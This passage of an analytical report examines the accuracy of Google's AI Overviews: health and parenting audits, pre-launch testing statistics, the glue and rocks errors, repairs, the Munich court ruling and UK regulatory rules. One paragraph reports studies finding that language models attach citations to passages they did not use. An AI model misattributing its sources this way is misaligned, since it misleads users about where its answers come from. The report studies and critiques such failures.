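Asking about specific mistakes seems to catch more than asking a general question. When the criterion was that an answer contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of summaries passed. But of the passing summaries that had a named claim to avoid, 28% contained such a claim.

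The summaries did better on emergencies. In 413 conversations where the person might need urgent care, 94.9% of the summaries recommended it with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

### Advice for parents

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025 and judged the answers by hand. Nearly all the AI Overviews were relevant to the question, but only 11% included advice to consult a health professional, as did 7% of the featured snippets.

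The other 89% were not necessarily unsafe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which searches need a safeguard, and a question about when babies start to smile doesn't need one. Safeguards were somewhat more common for yes-or-no questions, many of which asked whether something, such as juice for infants, was safe or unsafe. Depending on the wording, between 13% and 21% of those summaries explicitly told the reader to consult a professional. These figures don't contradict the good result for emergencies, since the questions were very different and the studies were 17 months apart.

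Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 results pages, and the two were inconsistent on about a third of them. Most often they gave different numbers, such as how long something lasts. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up 1.8% of the pairs. A mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it is a warning sign that is easy to detect without knowing the correct answer, and Google could check for it before showing either box.

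Hu and colleagues also found 157 summaries that were present in the code of the results page but hidden from the user. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and only 31% were consistent with the featured snippet, compared with 67%. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The seven hidden messages in the trending searches also suggested that Google sometimes writes a summary and then withholds it, but these 157 summaries are much stronger evidence. Their lower quality suggests that Google's final check keeps some poor summaries from users.

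### Good sources, supported claims and true answers

It would be convenient if one of the three measures could stand in for the others, so that a summary with reputable, supportive sources was also likely to be right. In the health study, they barely moved together. Agnoli and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They compared each measure with a combined score for accuracy and completeness:

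| Measure | Correlation with the physicians' score |
|---|---|
| Share of statements supported | 0.01 |
| Source quality, journal criteria | −0.05 |
| Source quality, HONcode criteria | 0.10 |

Summaries with no sources earned 40.4% of the points, and those with sources earned 39.2%. In the trending searches, too, the quality of a source was unrelated to whether it supported the claim.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so a summary that follows them closely would repeat their faults. Gemini may be answering mostly from what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

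Bad source pages are probably the weakest explanation, because the summaries lost most of their points for leaving things out rather than for repeating errors. Answering from memory fits better with the finding that summaries without links did just as well, although those summaries may still have used retrieved pages. The model's memory is also likely to be more reliable for common medical advice, which appears many times in the training text, than for an obscure date.

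Experiments on other systems show that models sometimes add citations to statements they have already written. For *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), researchers took statements from answers by Cohere's Command R+ model and pasted them into other documents. If the model then cited a document just because it contained the statement, it was probably matching words rather than crediting a source it had used. The results led the researchers to suspect that this is common.

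In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one citation in seven pointed to a passage the model hadn't really used when answering questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded the model for correct answers didn't reduce the rate. Neither experiment involved Google's system, and if one in seven is typical, most citations still point to passages the model used.

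If a model answers from memory and then cites a good page that agrees, the agreement is still some evidence that the answer is right. It stops being evidence only if the match is superficial, as when the page repeats the same words but rejects the claim.

A simpler explanation is that the two scores measure different things. The physicians' score depended heavily on what a summary left out, but support concerns only what it includes, so a three-sentence summary could have perfect support and still lose most of its points from the physicians. Mistakes by HallOumi and GPT-4.1 would weaken any remaining connection between the scores but would probably not hide a strong one.

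Oumi's data support this reading. Its accuracy score didn't penalise omissions, and the linked passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct summaries but only about half of those in wrong ones. Facebook also made up a slightly smaller share of the citations in accurate answers (5%) than in inaccurate ones (7%). Support from the cited pages may therefore be a modest sign of accuracy for short factual questions and almost none for long medical ones.

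Telling the explanations apart would require experiments on Gemini itself. Agnoli and colleagues propose asking it the same health questions with and without search. If the answers scored the same, the retrieved pages would be contributing little. Google could also change one fact on a retrieved page and check whether the summary changed.

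## Testing before launch

Outside researchers can check AI Overviews only after Google releases them. Google says it tested the feature extensively beforehand, but people were sharing summaries about glue and rocks within days of the launch. Although Google has published almost none of its test results, it has described its methods in enough detail to show which errors the tests were likely to catch.

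### What Google tested

In its account of the 2024 errors, Google listed three kinds of test: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), evaluations on samples of typical searches, and trials on a share of live search traffic. Google's 2025 paper adds scores from its search quality raters and side-by-side comparisons. Neither account gives the number of searches, the pass mark or the failures that testers found.

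Google had published a little more in May 2023, when it announced the trial of the Search Generative Experience (SGE). *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023) described both broad sets of representative searches and focused studies of topics with known quality risks. Google Research (2023) described test sets that include "implicit" cases, where an innocent request produces a harmful answer. A question about pizza that returns advice to use glue is one such case. But this was a general method for generative AI, and the Search team may not have used it on AI Overviews.

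Venkatachary also reported that human evaluators were more likely to trust fluent, conversational answers and less likely to catch the errors in them. Google responded by making SGE less conversational. That was sensible, but the summaries are still fluent, and an evaluator who doesn't look up the facts could easily approve a wrong one. Google could measure the problem by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many its evaluators catch.

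Live trials have a different weakness in that most searchers don't know the right answer either. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Surveying Searchers If SGE Is More Helpful Than Traditional Search* described a survey in which Google showed people two results pages and asked which was more helpful. The survey measures preference, and people can prefer the page with the wrong answer. Complaints are also a biased signal. Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* pointed out in 2017 that people who search for whether Barack Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to read that he is, while those who would object probably never run the search.

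The SGE trial also differed from the launch. Its users had opted in and saw a warning that the feature was experimental. According to Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience*, SGE often declined medical and financial questions, and sometimes asked whether the user wanted a summary before writing one. In 2023 it ran on older models, including PaLM 2. Because of these differences, a good record in the trial would have been only partial evidence that the public version was ready.

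### "On par" with featured snippets

Google's main claim about accuracy was that its tests had found AI Overviews "on par" with featured snippets, but it gave no figure for either. In 2018, Google had cited a test by Stone Temple, a marketing agency, that found snippets and similar boxes to be 97.4% accurate. If AI Overviews matched that rate, they would give 26 million wrong answers in every billion.

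How much "on par" means depends on the size of the test. Suppose Google had scored 1,000 snippets and 1,000 summaries, and found that 2.6% of the snippets and 3.6% of the summaries were wrong. The summaries would have been wrong nearly 40% more often, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so Google couldn't have ruled out that the two were equally accurate. Google presumably used larger samples, but it hasn't published their size.

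### Warnings before the launch

Google already knew about several of the weaknesses that became famous in 2024. Venkatachary's list of known limitations begins with cases where SGE found a suitable page but misread its language slightly, which changed the meaning. Something similar probably happened with the book chapter about Obama. Venkatachary also mentions data voids and says Google aimed not to have SGE write summaries for them. Neither the May version nor the October 2023 revision lists satire or jokes among the limitations.

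Users found problems during the trial. In August 2023, Gizmodo's *‘Benefits of Slavery:’ Google’s AI Search Gives Ridiculous and Wrong Answers* reported that Lily Ray searched for "benefits of slavery" and got a list of advantages. Another user asked how to cook *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom, and got step-by-step instructions that included leaching out the toxins with water, although those toxins don't dissolve in water. Gizmodo thought the system had confused the mushroom with a less dangerous relative. SGE also priced a Toblerone bar at $129.87 when Walmart was charging $2.38.

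Google replied that SGE was an experiment limited to people who had opted in, and that it was working on these problems. It stopped showing AI answers for some of the searches immediately after Gizmodo asked about them. Ray accepted that the trial was meant to find blind spots but thought Google should do such work "in private". The mushroom recipe, which was at least as dangerous as the glue recipe, appeared nine months before the launch.

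Featured snippets had shown similar problems for a decade. In 2017, The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news* collected several bad examples. One named Warren Harding and four other presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, citing a Nigerian news site that had taken the story from another website. Another presented a Monty Python joke as an answer. Fortune (2017) reported that Google Home, a smart speaker that reads snippets aloud, had told a BBC journalist that Obama was planning a "Communist coup d'etat".

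Search Engine Land described a 2014 snippet that named Obama as king of the United States. After Search Engine Land reported the mistake, its own article became the source for the same answer, and it was still the source in 2017. The same thing happened with the glue advice ten years later. Roytburg cites a report in The Verge that Google repeated the advice and now credited a Business Insider article about the incident.

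Google responded to the snippet errors in 2018 by acknowledging that it hadn't given enough weight to authoritative sources on "rare and fringe queries". It gave its raters more examples of low-quality pages, and its systems began withholding some snippets. In August 2022, Google gave the example of a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had returned a snippet with the correct date of the assassination. An update cut the number of snippets on such false-premise searches by 40%.

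Google could have foreseen the kind of mistake AI Overviews made, even though the individual answers were hard to predict. A tester who had read Google's own posts would have known that its answer boxes failed on rare searches, false premises and subjects with few good pages, and would have had good reason to ask about eating something that isn't food. Casey Newton doubted in Platformer that anyone inside Google had thought to ask about making spaghetti with gasoline, and he is probably right about that exact question.

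### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a summary has a probability *p* of containing a serious error. The chance that *n* independent random searches all come back clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives approximately

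*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random searches with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 21 million | 1 in 7 million | 143 |

A test of 10,000 searches that finds no serious errors is still compatible with up to 300,000 serious errors in a billion summaries. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is.

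Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a drug may have side effects even if a trial finds none, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, if evaluators of AI summaries notice only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or 1 in 1,667 for ten thousand searches.

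*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex. If 50 of the 10,000 searches led mainly to jokes and none of those 50 produced a bad answer, the limit for that kind of search would be 3/50, or 6%. A large test can therefore provide almost no information about the searches most likely to go wrong.

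Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 7 million would take about 21 million searches without a failure. If each summary took a minute to check, 175 people would need a year to check them all. Google could have a model check them instead, but if the model wrongly flagged one good summary in a thousand, people would have to review 21,000 false alarms.

### One in 7 million of what?

In its post about the 2024 errors, Google said it had found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. That figure covers only policy violations, and the actual error rate is certainly much higher.

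Google's content policies cover material that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited. A summary that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening is inaccurate but doesn't violate these policies. Google didn't say whether it had counted the glue answer as a violation.

"Unique queries" means that Google counted each distinct search once, however many people ran it. Suppose that AI Overviews appeared on 70 million distinct searches, that people ran each one ten times on average, and that nine of them produced a violation. The rate per unique query would be about 1 in 7.8 million. But if one of the nine was a popular search that showed the bad summary 100,000 times, then at least 1 in 7,000 of the summaries people saw would have been in violation. (These numbers are invented. If all nine searches were rare ones, the rate per summary could be lower than the rate per query.)

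The figure also covers only the violations Google "found". Google mentioned it just after describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports, and didn't describe any random check of millions of summaries. If the count came from reports, it leaves out every violation that nobody reported. Drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients.

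### Why typical searches aren't enough

A sample of typical searches is the right way to estimate average quality, but it contains few unusual ones. Google said in 2018 that 15% of a typical day's searches had never been made before. Search Engine Land had put the total at more than 5 billion a day, so at least 750 million were new. A test set made from the previous month's searches would include none of these.

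Even a random sample can miss failures on rare types of search. Suppose that one search in 2,000 is absurd or assumes something false, and that the system fails on a fifth of those. A random sample of 10,000 searches would contain about five of them and produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. Over a billion summaries, the same system would fail on about 100,000 such searches. If testers instead wrote 500 searches of this type, they would see about 100 failures.

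The launch also changed what people searched for. Searches about eating rocks suddenly increased, and Google saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. People who type a silly question to get a silly answer are unlikely to act on it, so these searches probably cause less harm than one would expect from their number. But they can expose a weakness that also affects sincere questions, such as the one about pizza.

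The same search can give different answers at different times because the model generates text partly by chance and the retrieved pages change as the web and Google's ranking change. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode with history questions for its assessment *Google Search* (2026). The answers to 43% of the repeated questions differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. AI Overviews gave entirely different answers on different runs when asked who created the first accurate world map.

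Differences between runs aren't always errors, but they make a single run weak evidence. If a dangerous answer appears in 5% of runs, testing the search once has a 5% chance of catching it. The chance rises to 64% with twenty runs and about 95% with sixty.

### Forecasting failures from repeated runs

Repeated runs can also help predict failures that no test has produced yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even when it usually produced a good one. They then looked at how the highest risk of any query in the set grew as the set got larger.

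The pattern they found was fairly regular. If *p* is the risk of the riskiest query, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the factor is one half:

| Queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Its chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A company that tested only the first thousand queries, once each, would probably see nothing wrong with the riskiest one. But based on the trend, it could expect the first 100,000 queries people send to include one that fails more than a third of the time.

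Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Forecasts this imprecise can still separate a remote possibility from a near certainty. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after launch as testers did before it, so it would have done little to help predict a sudden rise in questions about rocks. It would be more useful within a set of searches that testers had already identified as risky.

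### A better test plan

A better plan would start with a random sample of traffic to measure the average error rate. Google could draw 10,000 searches from its live logs, including that day's new ones, and check the answers against evidence from outside the summaries. Popular searches should be proportionately more likely to be chosen, so that the result reflects what people see. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

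The plan would then add deliberate sets for the known weaknesses:

| Set | Where the searches come from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | Headlines from satirical sites, rewritten as questions, including articles that other sites have copied | Presenting the joke as fact |
| Forum jokes | Titles of advice threads that contain a joke answer | Repeating the joke as advice |
| False premises | Pairs of similar questions, one with a true assumption and one with a false one | Accepting the false assumption or rejecting the true one |
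| Data voids | Invented sayings, obscure places, products with only one interested source | A confident answer without a reliable source |
| Health | Questions from doctors, who also name the mistakes to avoid | Making one of those mistakes or missing an emergency |

Engineers should see only part of each set of test searches. If they see all of it, they can fix those searches without fixing the underlying weakness, and the next test will make the product look better than it is.

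The failure rates from these sets will look alarming because the searches are hard. To estimate their effect on real traffic, Google could multiply each rate by the share of searches of that type and add the results. If searches that lead to satire make up 1 in 10,000 searches and the system fails on 20% of them, they cause 1 failure per 50,000 searches, or 20,000 per billion. The shares will change after launch, so Google would be wise to repeat the calculation assuming that unusual searches are ten or a hundred times as common.

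Common Sense Media's assessment shows that a plan like this is practical. Its testers ran seven sets of tests, with more than 2,600 interactions, in six weeks, using accounts set up for children. AI Overviews were right on 85–90% of questions about current facts such as officeholders and sports records, but they rejected false premises only about half the time. For example, they described a unanimous Supreme Court ruling on student privacy that didn't exist. On 214 prompts where the testers thought a child needed a crisis line or medical help, AI Overviews offered suitable help 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%.

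The testers chose the prompts, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary searches. The organisation's institute is also partly funded by makers of some of the products it evaluates. A single average would have hidden the poor result on crises, but the assessment rated each harm by its severity and likelihood, and required at least 95% detection of clear crises whatever the other scores.

Google could weight errors in a similar way. Suppose version A makes 200 minor errors and one dangerous error per 10,000 summaries, while version B makes 300 minor errors per 10,000 and one dangerous error per 100,000. Version A is more accurate, but if a dangerous error counts as much as 1,000 minor ones, A scores 1,200 points of harm per 10,000 summaries and B scores 400. People will disagree about the weights, which is a good reason to choose them before seeing the results.

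Testers should repeat searches mainly in the deliberate sets. Running 10,000 different searches once gives a better estimate of the average than running 1,000 searches ten times each, but testers should run a question about a child's medicine many times because a rare bad answer could do serious harm.

The last part of the plan is to release the feature in stages, with stopping rules that Google sets beforehand. Newton suggested starting with a few narrow categories. Google could also begin with a small random share of all users, who would be more representative than volunteers. Suppose the first stage shows 100,000 summaries, and the rule is to pause as soon as checkers confirm two dangerous answers. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and the checkers miss nothing, the rule will stop the release about 96% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, it will still do so about 26% of the time.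 A stricter rule would therefore protect people better but cause more false alarms.

Google released the feature gradually, but it hasn't published a rule for when to stop the rollout. Without one, it is tempting to explain away each failure. When reporters asked about the errors of May 2024, a Google spokesperson called them "isolated examples".

### Which tests would have caught glue and rocks

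The judgements in the table are estimates. "Probably" means the test would have exposed the weakness behind the answer, even if it did not include the same search.

| Test | Glue on pizza | A rock a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random searches | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Satire set | Unlikely | Probably |
| Forum-joke set | Probably | Unlikely |
| False-premise and data-void sets | Unlikely | Probably |
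| Repeated runs | Only with the right set | Only with the right set |
| Release in stages | Probably, after some people had seen it | Possibly, since few people would ask |

The satire set could have included the rock question itself, because the Onion headline "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day" easily becomes a question about how many rocks to eat. The Onion has published too many headlines to test them all, but the system would probably have treated some of the others as fact. Testers could have found the glue answer just as easily by starting from its source, because the Reddit thread's title was almost the same as the search.

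These sets are much easier to design after seeing the errors than before, so the table makes the plan look more effective than it would have been. The sets for false premises and data voids are the fairest test of what Google could have foreseen, because it had publicly described both problems by 2022. Those sets would probably have exposed the weakness behind the rocks answer but not the one behind the glue answer.

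### The case for releasing sooner

Google argued that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". This is true because a failure that happens once in ten million summaries will almost never appear in a test of reasonable size, but will happen about a hundred times in a billion summaries. The Outline made a similar point about featured snippets in 2017, arguing that Google could improve them fastest by releasing them and learning from how people used them.

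Delaying a launch also deprives people of correct answers. A 2017 Search Engine Land article criticized snippets but gave the example of standing at an open refrigerator, asking a speaker whether guinea pigs can eat grapes, and getting an immediate answer.

Viral screenshots don't measure how bad the launch was, because people shared the funniest answers and ignored the correct ones. A hundred real errors would be a rate of 1 in 10,000 if Google had shown a million summaries, but 1 in 10 million if it had shown a billion. Google may have been right that most AI Overviews were fine, though its own figures aren't enough to confirm it.

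These are better arguments against a very long trial than against deliberately built test sets. A small team could turn a thousand satirical headlines into questions in a few days, and Google had a year between announcing SGE and launching AI Overviews. Errors that appear only at scale are also a reason to release in stages, because a stage with a million users can reveal many of the same failures while exposing far fewer people to them.

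There is some good evidence that competition made Google less patient. Fortune (2023) described the company as worried that ChatGPT would threaten its dominance of search, when Microsoft had already added the technology to Bing. After the errors of May 2024, Liz Reid told staff at a company-wide meeting that Google should take risks "thoughtfully" and "act with urgency", according to audio obtained by CNBC, whose report EMEA Tribune republished. She also said that Google should test extensively but "won't always find everything". The recording is strong evidence that Google's leaders accepted some public errors in order to move quickly, but it doesn't show that they skipped any particular test.

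## Correcting errors after launch and answering for them

Some wrong AI Overviews will reach the public however well Google tests them. Google can then block the summary for a single search, change a rule for a whole class of searches, or improve how the system chooses and reads pages. It can also leave the summary up and rely on readers to check it.

Blocking a summary is quick but fixes only one search. If Google had blocked only the summary for "cheese not sticking to pizza" in 2024, people who typed "why does my cheese slide off" could still have got the advice about glue. A rule against using forum posts in cooking answers would cover both searches, but it would also exclude a keen baker's tip about oven temperature. A model that could identify the glue advice as a joke would leave it out and still include the tip. This is the best repair but also the hardest, because changing the model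 affects every other answer and can introduce errors that nobody is looking for.

### The repairs of May 2024 and the glue answer that came back

Google wrote in its account of the 2024 errors that it doesn't fix searches one by one, but works on updates that help with broad sets of them. It had made more than a dozen technical changes in about two weeks, and described a handful. But it was also removing individual summaries that broke its content policies.

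Soon after Google announced these repairs, The Verge reported, in an article Roytburg cited on 12 June 2024, that asking Google how much glue to add to pizza still produced the old advice, now credited to Business Insider. The table gives estimates of which announced repairs should have prevented this.

| Repair | Should it have stopped the glue answer in June? |
|---|---|
| Detect nonsensical searches | Yes, since no sensible recipe includes glue |
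| Limit satire and humour | Probably not, because the source was a news article |
| Limit user-generated content in advice | No, for the same reason |
| Withhold summaries where they weren't helpful | Possibly |
| Extra restrictions for health | Only if the system treated eating glue as a health matter |
| Remove summaries that break content policies | Possibly, once someone had reported it |

Google's limit on user-generated content may have worked as intended. It could have excluded the Reddit comment but still let in the same advice from a respectable news site. Restricting one kind of source doesn't block a bad claim that also appears in another kind.

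Fortune's reporters then tried several searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no AI Overview. Google may have blocked those searches after The Verge's report, or the reporters may have used different words. The evidence for the second glue answer is therefore weaker than for the first answer, which Google admitted.

Roytburg saw a feedback loop in which journalists who write about a wrong answer help to keep it appearing. As with the hot-dog hoax, that can happen only if the system counts a report of a claim as support for the claim.

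### Two withdrawn searches about liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported on misleading health summaries. When it searched "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the AI Overview listed numbers without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Someone with liver disease could compare a test result with those numbers and wrongly conclude that they were healthy. The news site Travel Tomorrow reported that searches about women's cancer tests also produced "completely wrong" information, and experts warned that such errors could lead people to ignore real symptoms.

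The health summaries that reporters picked out as examples include a kind of error that is easy to miss, since each number for the liver tests might be correct for some patients. These selected examples can't show how often health summaries are wrong.

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the summaries it had reviewed linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. A summary can still mislead when its sources are reputable, because a model can take a range from a reliable hospital page and leave out the sentence explaining whom it applies to.

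Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the liver search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests" (LFTs). The Guardian then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which initially still produced summaries. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* also reports that Google removed the summaries for specific phrases, not for health searches in general.

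Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google wouldn't comment on individual removals and said it focuses on broad improvements. Google may well have blocked two phrases while its engineers worked on something better. But even if it made broader changes, 96.4% of the long health questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked in September still got a summary.

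Checking a repair against reworded searches takes little work. If a wrong summary survives for one wording in ten, two rewordings chosen at random would expose it only 19% of the time, while fifty would expose it more than 99% of the time. Google could generate the rewordings automatically and keep them as a permanent test, so that the error doesn't return with a later model.

Instead of withdrawing the summary, Google could have rewritten it to explain that normal ranges vary between patients and laboratories. It could also have told readers to start with the range on their own test report and ask their doctor about it.

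### Can readers do the checking?

Readers who open the cited links can catch some errors that Google has missed, but very few readers open them. If the 1% click rate that Pew found in 2025 also applies to wrong summaries, a wrong summary shown 10,000 times would lead to about 100 visits to cited pages. Some of those visits would be to pages unrelated to the mistake.

People can also compare a summary with the ordinary results below it, but the 38% fall in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests they do less of that too. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the summaries, so it is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between different searches would be.

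Some people who don't click through to a source have no need to, such as someone who only wants the year a song came out and gets the right one. But if the summaries mostly saved people unnecessary clicks, one might expect satisfaction to rise, and Agarwal and Sen found no improvement.

In 2024, Google said that visits from results pages with AI Overviews were of higher quality because people were more likely to stay on the page. That can be true even if publishers and readers both lose. Suppose that of every 100 people who used to click through, 60 stayed and 40 soon left. If summaries remove 30 of those who left and 8 of those who stayed, the share who stay rises from 60% to 84%, even though the number who stay to read the page falls from 60 to 52.

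When readers check sources, it does more to expose errors for correction than to protect each reader. Melanie Mitchell opened the citation behind the false claim about Barack Obama's religion and helped to get it corrected for everyone. This works only if enough people see the error. If only 20 people see a wrong answer about an obscure medicine, and each has a 1% chance of opening a source, there is an 82% chance that none of them will.

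Links may also reassure people who never open them, much as fluent wording reassured Google's human evaluators in 2023. Researchers could test this fairly by showing people the same wrong summary with relevant links, with irrelevant links and with no links, and asking how much they believed it.

### Warnings and better links

Google's help page is honest that the summaries can contain mistakes, but a warning that applies to every summary doesn't help readers find the wrong ones. If a warning were attached to a particular sentence, such as a note that two sources give different dates, readers would know where to look.

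Google has also said that its summaries will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's article in the Guardian, accused the company of playing down its warnings that medical answers may be wrong. Placement matters a lot because a parent who reads a dose at the top of the page may stop before reaching a caution at the bottom.

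Google has put more effort into links. In May 2026 it introduced five changes to them, including links within the text of an answer. In October it moved inline links higher in more responses and expanded the carousels of a user's Preferred Sources, the outlets that person has chosen to see more often. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) and *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) reported the October change.

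A link beside a claim makes checking faster than a list of sites at the end of the answer, but it doesn't give people a reason to doubt the claim. Preferred Sources could help readers who have chosen careful publishers, but it could equally show people with a false belief more outlets that share it. Pew collected its data before all of these changes, so the click rate may have risen since. For accuracy, it would be more useful to measure how many planted errors readers notice under each design than how often they click.

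### The Munich ruling

Someone harmed by a false summary can't make other people check it. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two related German publishers.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a January search for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. Its first source was a law firm's article that warned about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

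Google raised the suspicion itself, then confirmed it and cited a page about a different company. The system had apparently combined information about separate companies, just as a summary about lawns might combine incompatible advice from two pages.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A very similar summary was still appearing on 10 February. On 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the summaries began to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning, so it's unclear whether the complaint had any effect.

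German courts usually expect a search engine to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it can't vet every page it lists. Google argued that AI Overviews deserve the same treatment. The court disagreed, mainly because it regarded the summary as Google's own statement. The model had reworded the material, arranged it under new headings, added advice on what to do, and introduced a connection between companies that was on none of the linked pages.

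The judges also thought Google could check such a statement against the pages behind it without contacting anyone, which is essentially the support test that researchers run on thousands of summaries. They thought Google's view would leave a gap in the law, because the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the claim, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

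Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a self-contained false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. That is a strong point, since Google promotes AI Overviews as a faster way to find information.

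The court didn't drop the case just because the false text had disappeared. Google hadn't given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and it couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. The court's decision seems right, given what happened with the glue answer. Each further violation could now cost Google up to €250,000.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It is an interim decision by a first-instance court, which treated the claims as untrue largely because the publishers submitted a sworn statement and Google presented little evidence against it. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one about working with a debt collector and one about a sentence that wasn't in the summaries. It also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because someone had already complained in this case. The case concerned damage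 to a company's reputation, so the ruling offers little to a reader who followed bad medical advice.

According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google responded that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web. This response fairly describes the aim, but it doesn't address the court's finding that this summary contained a claim that appeared on none of the linked pages.

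A more serious objection to this kind of liability is that if Google must be able to prove every unflattering statement, it may stop summarising warnings about companies that really do cheat people. Google had pointed to real customer complaints about unfulfilled subscriptions, but the court replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove the accusations are true. Attributing the complaint ("several reviewers report that their magazines never arrived") would be more accurate than stating it as fact and might carry less legal risk, though the court didn't decide that.

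### What Britain requires

A court can deal with a false summary only after somebody sues. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, has instead set general rules for how Google uses other people's pages. It imposed them on 3 June 2026 and gave Google until 3 December to comply with most of them (*The publisher conduct requirement*). The rules define a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so they cover a gardener's blog as well as a national newspaper.

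Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from grounding. It must let them withhold whole sections of a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from 3 March 2027 single pages as well. Google may not lower their ordinary search rankings for doing so.

Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute material clearly and accurately. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026). Google objected that strict requirements might reduce clicks and that it is inherently difficult to determine which sources contributed significantly to an answer. The CMA settled for requiring a clear way to reach the source and left the design to Google.

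Google's second objection is one more reason not to assume that a link shows where a sentence came from.

Google must explain how it measures factuality, but it doesn't have to publish the results. The CMA reasoned that figures from Google alone could put it at a competitive disadvantage, since people couldn't compare them with figures for rival services. That is a reasonable argument against ranking Google without its rivals, but a weaker one against publishing a figure with its method or giving the regulator one in confidence. Without any figure, outsiders can't tell whether the measures Google describes are working.

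Publishers will get more data than readers will. Google must show each publisher how often its material appears in AI features, how many people click, and the click-through rate, separately from ordinary search. Google doesn't have to separate the figures for AI Overviews from those for AI Mode, so these reports won't show how often people check the sources of an AI Overview.

Google's first compliance report is due by 3 January 2027 and must describe how publishers are using the controls. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or non-confidential version of each report.

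### What Google disclosed in November

The document on attribution and factuality that Google released in November covers much of what the CMA asked it to explain. According to Schwartz, its subjects include checks before a response appears, evaluation afterwards, continuous improvement, and how to report problems. Google wrote that its AI features are integrated directly with its core ranking and quality systems.

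Google also tells website owners what to do if a summary misattributes their material, which is useful for a newspaper whose report Google has credited to someone else. The Munich publishers had a different problem, since their own pages weren't the source of the accusation. A complaints process for people in their position should have a deadline and should pause the disputed sentence during the review. Google could first quickly compare the sentence with the cited pages and pause it only if it fails that check, because pausing every disputed sentence would let dishonest companies suppress true warnings.

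### Who leaves when publishers can opt out

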